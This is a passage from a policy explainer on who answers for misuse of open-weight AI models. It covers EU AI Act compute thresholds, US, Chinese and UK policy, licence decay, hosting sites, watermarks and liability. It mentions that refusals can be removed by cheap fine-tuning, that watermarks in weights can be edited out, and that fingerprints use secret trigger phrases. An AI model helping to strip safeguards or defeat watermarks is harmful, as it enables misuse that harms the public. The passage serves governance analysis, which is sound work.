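| Fine-tuner | Its training data, and the model's behaviour before and after | Publication of its own version | The licence, and EU duties if the change is large enough |
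| Hosting site | Files, descriptions and uploaders' accounts | Further downloads from its site | Its own rules, and laws on illegal content |
| Inference provider | Requests, answers and payment details | Any request or account on its service | Its contracts and general law |
| App builder | What people do in the app | Features, answers and accounts in the app | Consumer and product law, and EU rules on sensitive uses of AI |
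| User | Their own purpose | Their own actions | Criminal and civil law |

The developer knows the model best but cannot see the app. The app builder can see the conversation but may know little about the model's training. The Lyon firm had the best chance of finding this fault, because it could have repeated the developer's safety tests after fine-tuning. The inference provider or the app builder could still have caught the question with a filter. If the user had downloaded the Lyon version instead, nobody else would have seen the question.

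A closed service has a shorter chain, consisting of the developer, the app builder and the user. The developer stores the model, runs it and controls any fine-tuning, so it can do most of what four separate parties do in the open chain. It may still know little about an app's users. But a government that wants a model withdrawn needs to approach only one company, as the United States did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

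### Why repairs stop partway

A closed developer can repair its model for everyone at once, but Tse and colleagues point out that a repair to an open model works only if downstream companies adopt it. In the example, the Lyon firm would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected model and test the result. The inference provider would then have to replace the old version, and the app builder would have to check that the new one still worked in the app. If each had a 70% chance of doing its part within three months, the repair would reach the app's users in time in only 34% of cases (0.7³).

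Some companies won't know that a repair applies to their model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, describe a "hidden heritage" problem. Developers often train models on text or judgments from other models but rarely disclose this in a standard form, so a company can't tell whether its model has inherited a fault from one of those other models.

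Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 376 had some specific safety information. Much of this information was general warnings that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested it or when its safeguards failed. The most popular models were no better documented than the rest.

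### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it, to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act waives the first two duties, but not the other two, if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use.

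Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not count as open-source if it bans commercial use or requires large users to negotiate a separate agreement. Kimi K3's licence would probably not qualify, because it requires such an agreement from big companies that sell access to models.

A model with "systemic risk" loses the exemption. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The provider must then test the model against attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not it publishes the weights.

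Some of these duties are hard to carry out for a published model. Özcan and colleagues report that the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release and therefore encourages safeguards before release and clear warnings to downstream companies. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), written before the final version of the Code, found significant gaps in how the Act and the Code dealt with open models.

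A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. Tse and colleagues describe the principle, which is that the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines turn this into a test of computing power. The modifier normally becomes a provider if

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used for the original training

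If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document its own changes and any new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the duties that apply to such models.

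Under the guidelines, if a developer tries to avoid the Act by clearly excluding the EU from its release, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market counts as the model's provider. A small app builder could then owe duties for a model it did not train and may not be able to explain.

### A fine-tuner below the threshold and one above it

Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each fragment of text and *D* is the number of fragments it trains on. A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion weights per fragment and trains on 50 trillion fragments would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the Act would presume that it poses systemic risk. Someone who modifies this model would become a provider if the modification used more than 10²⁵ operations.

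| Modifier | Fragments of text | Compute | Share of the threshold | Provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Lyon firm, adding medical knowledge | 500 million | 3 × 10²⁰ | 0.003% | No |
| A large company, continuing the general training | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 120% | Yes |
| Someone removing the refusals with 100 examples | 50,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 0.0000003% | No |

The large company would have to notify the Commission and assess the risks of its new version. The Lyon firm has no provider duties for the model, although other laws may apply to what it sells.

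The last row shows a weakness in the test. It measures how much computing power someone used to modify a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they made it. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes almost no computing power, while a long training run might only improve its Portuguese. The test also misses some gains in ability. Z.ai more than doubled its model's score on writing exploits by changing only the later stage of training, and an outside team that did the same using less than a third of the original compute would fall below the threshold.

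The Commission calls the test indicative, so it could depart from the test in a particular case. A lower threshold would catch more of the dangerous changes, but it would also impose paperwork on thousands of harmless fine-tuners and still might not reach someone who anonymously removes a model's safeguards.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A recall cannot retrieve downloaded copies of an open model, so the threat of a fine is most useful before release, and mainly against developers that do business in Europe.

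### The United States

American federal policy relies mostly on voluntary measures. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the government can access certain models in the 30 days before their release.

On 4 August, the White House told companies that the reviews would cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt, and Xinhua reports the same of American ones. The exemption was to last "at least for now", according to CNN's *Open vs. closed: The debate shaping the future of AI* (2026), and Xinhua's sources said that open models might face review later if their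 abilities improved sharply. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the government still had not published the framework and that it was unclear which models it covered.

The policy covers closed models, which a developer can still withdraw after release, but exempts open-weight models, which it cannot. Yet the best reason to test a model before release is that it can't be withdrawn afterwards. There are practical reasons for the exemption. Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer for an American review, and the government wants to encourage American open models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also argued that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process. But rules on closed models would also go out of date quickly, so his argument does not explain why open ones should be exempt.

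On 29 September, six companies signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls and outside audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns that such commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court might therefore ask why a developer published weights without the kind of audit its competitors had agreed to.

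Congress may go further after the November elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a pending bill on advanced AI. Her version would require more reporting of safety incidents and override only weaker state laws. Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and wants liability rules. None of the changes that Lau and colleagues describe would settle who answers for a modified open model.

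California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to disclose safety risks, but only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The law applies to whoever used that much computing power, so it doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuners. Lau and colleagues think states may now move faster than Congress, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments.

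American officials had not imposed the sanctions they discussed in July by the autumn. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Zhou (2026) found no general ban on Chinese open-weight models as of mid-October and no trade blacklisting of their developers over distillation, but described technical defences against distillation and bans on government purchases.

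### China and the United Kingdom

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, gives guidance on open models in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the guidance asks developers and open-source communities to agree on common rules, specify prohibited uses, and tell users about the risks and their own security responsibilities. This spreads responsibility among developers, communities and users, but warnings do little to stop users who intend harm.

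In October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and science proposed export controls that could restrict some releases altogether. The controls would apply to 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds for AI models that include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion weights and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3 exceeds the weight threshold, with 2.8 trillion. The controls would not cover access through websites, apps and other hosted services, so they would favour closed release for the strongest Chinese models.

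The public could comment until 15 November, but companies had to start registering planned exports of the listed technologies immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that registration covers licensing Chinese technology abroad, and that what counts as an export is less clear for a model than for a physical good. Anyone abroad can download published weights, so a broad reading of "export" could cover most open releases above the thresholds. The draft also protects China's technological position, and a developer could comply without making its model safer.

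British debate has focused on how police would investigate misuse. In *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), the defence and security think tank RUSI asks the government to clarify, before criminals routinely use open-weight models, how investigatory powers apply to them.

When a suspect uses a closed service, police can ask the company for records. When the model runs on the suspect's own computer, they have to seize the computer or get a warrant to access it remotely. An inference provider falls between these cases, since it may have useful records but may also delete them quickly or operate from another country. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 was written with telephone and internet companies in mind, so new guidance could settle how it applies to inference providers. Özcan and colleagues expected a British AI bill in 2025, but the government did not introduce one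 that year.

### What licences can do

A developer can use its licence to forbid weapons work, surveillance or other harmful uses. Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, 61.4% had permissive licences, mostly standard software licences that allow almost any use. Only 21.2% had model cards that mentioned an acceptable-use policy.

Such policies are also hard to enforce. Copyright normally protects human work, so a court might decide that it does not cover weights produced by a training program. American courts have been sceptical of terms that appear only behind a link and that users never agreed to. Some developers also undermine their own rules. Alibaba, for example, has a usage policy for its Qwen models but publishes most of them under a licence that grants broad rights without mentioning the policy. Even if a licence is enforceable, the developer has to discover the breach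 first. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

Restrictions also disappear from view as people build new models from old ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined 2.14 million model repositories on Hugging Face. They traced 133,812 descendants of models whose licences restricted harmful uses and checked whether the restrictions were still visible. The share that still showed them halved every 1.31 steps, where each step is one fine-tuning, merge or compression. At that rate, about 59% would show them after one step and 20% after three.

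After seven steps, only 9% of the descendants had enough public information for an outsider to tell which restrictions applied. Those restrictions may still legally bind the user, since leaving out a label does not cancel a licence, but a company that wants to obey them may not know they exist.

More restrictions disappear when someone puts a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of the moves from model to application removed restrictive terms by applying a more permissive licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written specifically for AI models, many of which prohibit particular uses, were kept in only 4.2% of such moves.

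Much of this may be carelessness, which better software could correct. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that could resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. Xu and colleagues simulated two rules for hosting sites. The first, copying the parent model's licence to any version without one, worked only with near-complete enforcement, partly because some families of models have no stated licence to copy. The second, requiring every uploader to declare terms, helped even with moderate enforcement. Either rule would mainly help companies that want to comply, because criminals can ignore licence terms even when they are labelled accurately.

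### Hosting sites and inference providers

A hosting site can enforce a licence by removing the file, without going to court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) records that Hugging Face staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence in a public takedown decision. It also records that the site removed models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023. A site that can remove a dangerous model can also suppress political satire, so a legal duty to remove models would need clear grounds, published decisions and a right of appeal.

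A site that removes a stripped model also has to find copies of it. It can easily detect exact duplicates by comparing short codes computed from each file's contents. But compressing the model changes its code, so the site also needs a way to recognise altered versions.

Inference providers can do more, because they handle every request. A law could require those that run highly capable models to identify their customers, filter dangerous requests, keep records for a limited period and install important fixes. Tse and colleagues consider distribution platforms and downstream deployers the main parties that can still control access after release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

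These duties would make renting an open model more like using a closed service, with the same false alarms and loss of privacy. A hospital could avoid these problems by running the model itself, but a well-funded attacker could run it too. A customer can also rent bare chips and install the model on them. The owner of the chips then normally sees the bill but not the requests sent to the model. Requiring chip owners to inspect their customers' work would be much more intrusive than requiring an inference provider to filter its own service.

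### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output. In one common design for text, the software uses a secret key to divide the possible next fragments into two halves, differently at each step, and slightly favours one half. Ordinary text of 200 fragments should contain about 100 from the favoured halves. The probability that it would contain at least 140 by chance is less than one in ten million, so a text with that many almost certainly carries the watermark.

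A closed service can add the watermark on its server, where users can't switch it off, but someone running an open model can delete that step. Researchers have therefore tried to train the watermark into the weights, but Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning or editing the weights can remove it.

A fingerprint identifies the model rather than its output. For instance, a developer can train a model to give a strange answer to a secret phrase. If an unfamiliar model gives the same answer, it probably descends from the original. Other methods compare the models' weights. A hosting site could use these methods to find compressed copies of a banned model, and a developer could use them to warn companies whose models had inherited a fault.

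Tse and colleagues think both techniques can be defeated with some effort but still make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators afterwards. Neither technique identifies the person responsible. A watermark in a fraudulent email might show which model wrote it, but millions of people may have downloaded that model.

### Liability for distant misuse

The main objection to making developers pay for misuse is that they could no longer afford to publish weights. In 2024, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued against California's bill SB 1047, partly because no developer can predict every use of its model. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm from many of the versions that other people had altered.

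The objection is strongest when a developer must pay for all harm, however careful it was. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a model earns its developer $5 million and brings everyone else $100 million in benefits. There is a 1% chance that someone will misuse the model and cause $2 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $20 million. Publishing is worthwhile overall, but a developer liable for all the harm would expect to lose $15 million and would keep the model closed. A closed developer can pass some of its liability costs on to paying customers, but an open developer cannot charge most of the people who benefit.

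A developer that has to pay only when it has been careless might instead spend $1 million on worst-case testing, keep $4 million and publish. But if the tests show a 10% chance of misuse, the expected harm is $200 million, and publishing would be careless. Under this rule, however, victims get nothing from a developer that took proper care, so a government might want an insurance fund to compensate them.

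Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that companies should reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly argues in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that regulation should depend more on capability, risk and enforceable controls than on openness alone.

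Under this approach, each party in the poisoning case would answer for what it could reasonably have foreseen and controlled. The developer could not have foreseen this particular crime, but it could have foreseen that fine-tuning might weaken the model's refusals. It should have tested for that and warned the companies downstream. The Lyon firm should have retested its version. The inference provider and the app builder should have used suitable filters, and the user is responsible for the crime.

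European product law already divides responsibility in roughly this way. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for that product's defects. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it can be liable as its manufacturer. A patient harmed by the health app's bad advice could use the directive more easily than the victim of a deliberate poisoning, who would have to show that the answer was a defect and caused the harm.

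Dividing responsibility by control works poorly when someone anonymously removes a model's safeguards and a criminal runs it at home. The police may never identify either person, and the misuse may not involve a hosting site or inference provider. The developer is the only party a regulator can be sure of finding, but it gave up control when it published the weights, so any duty meant to prevent this kind of misuse has to apply before release.
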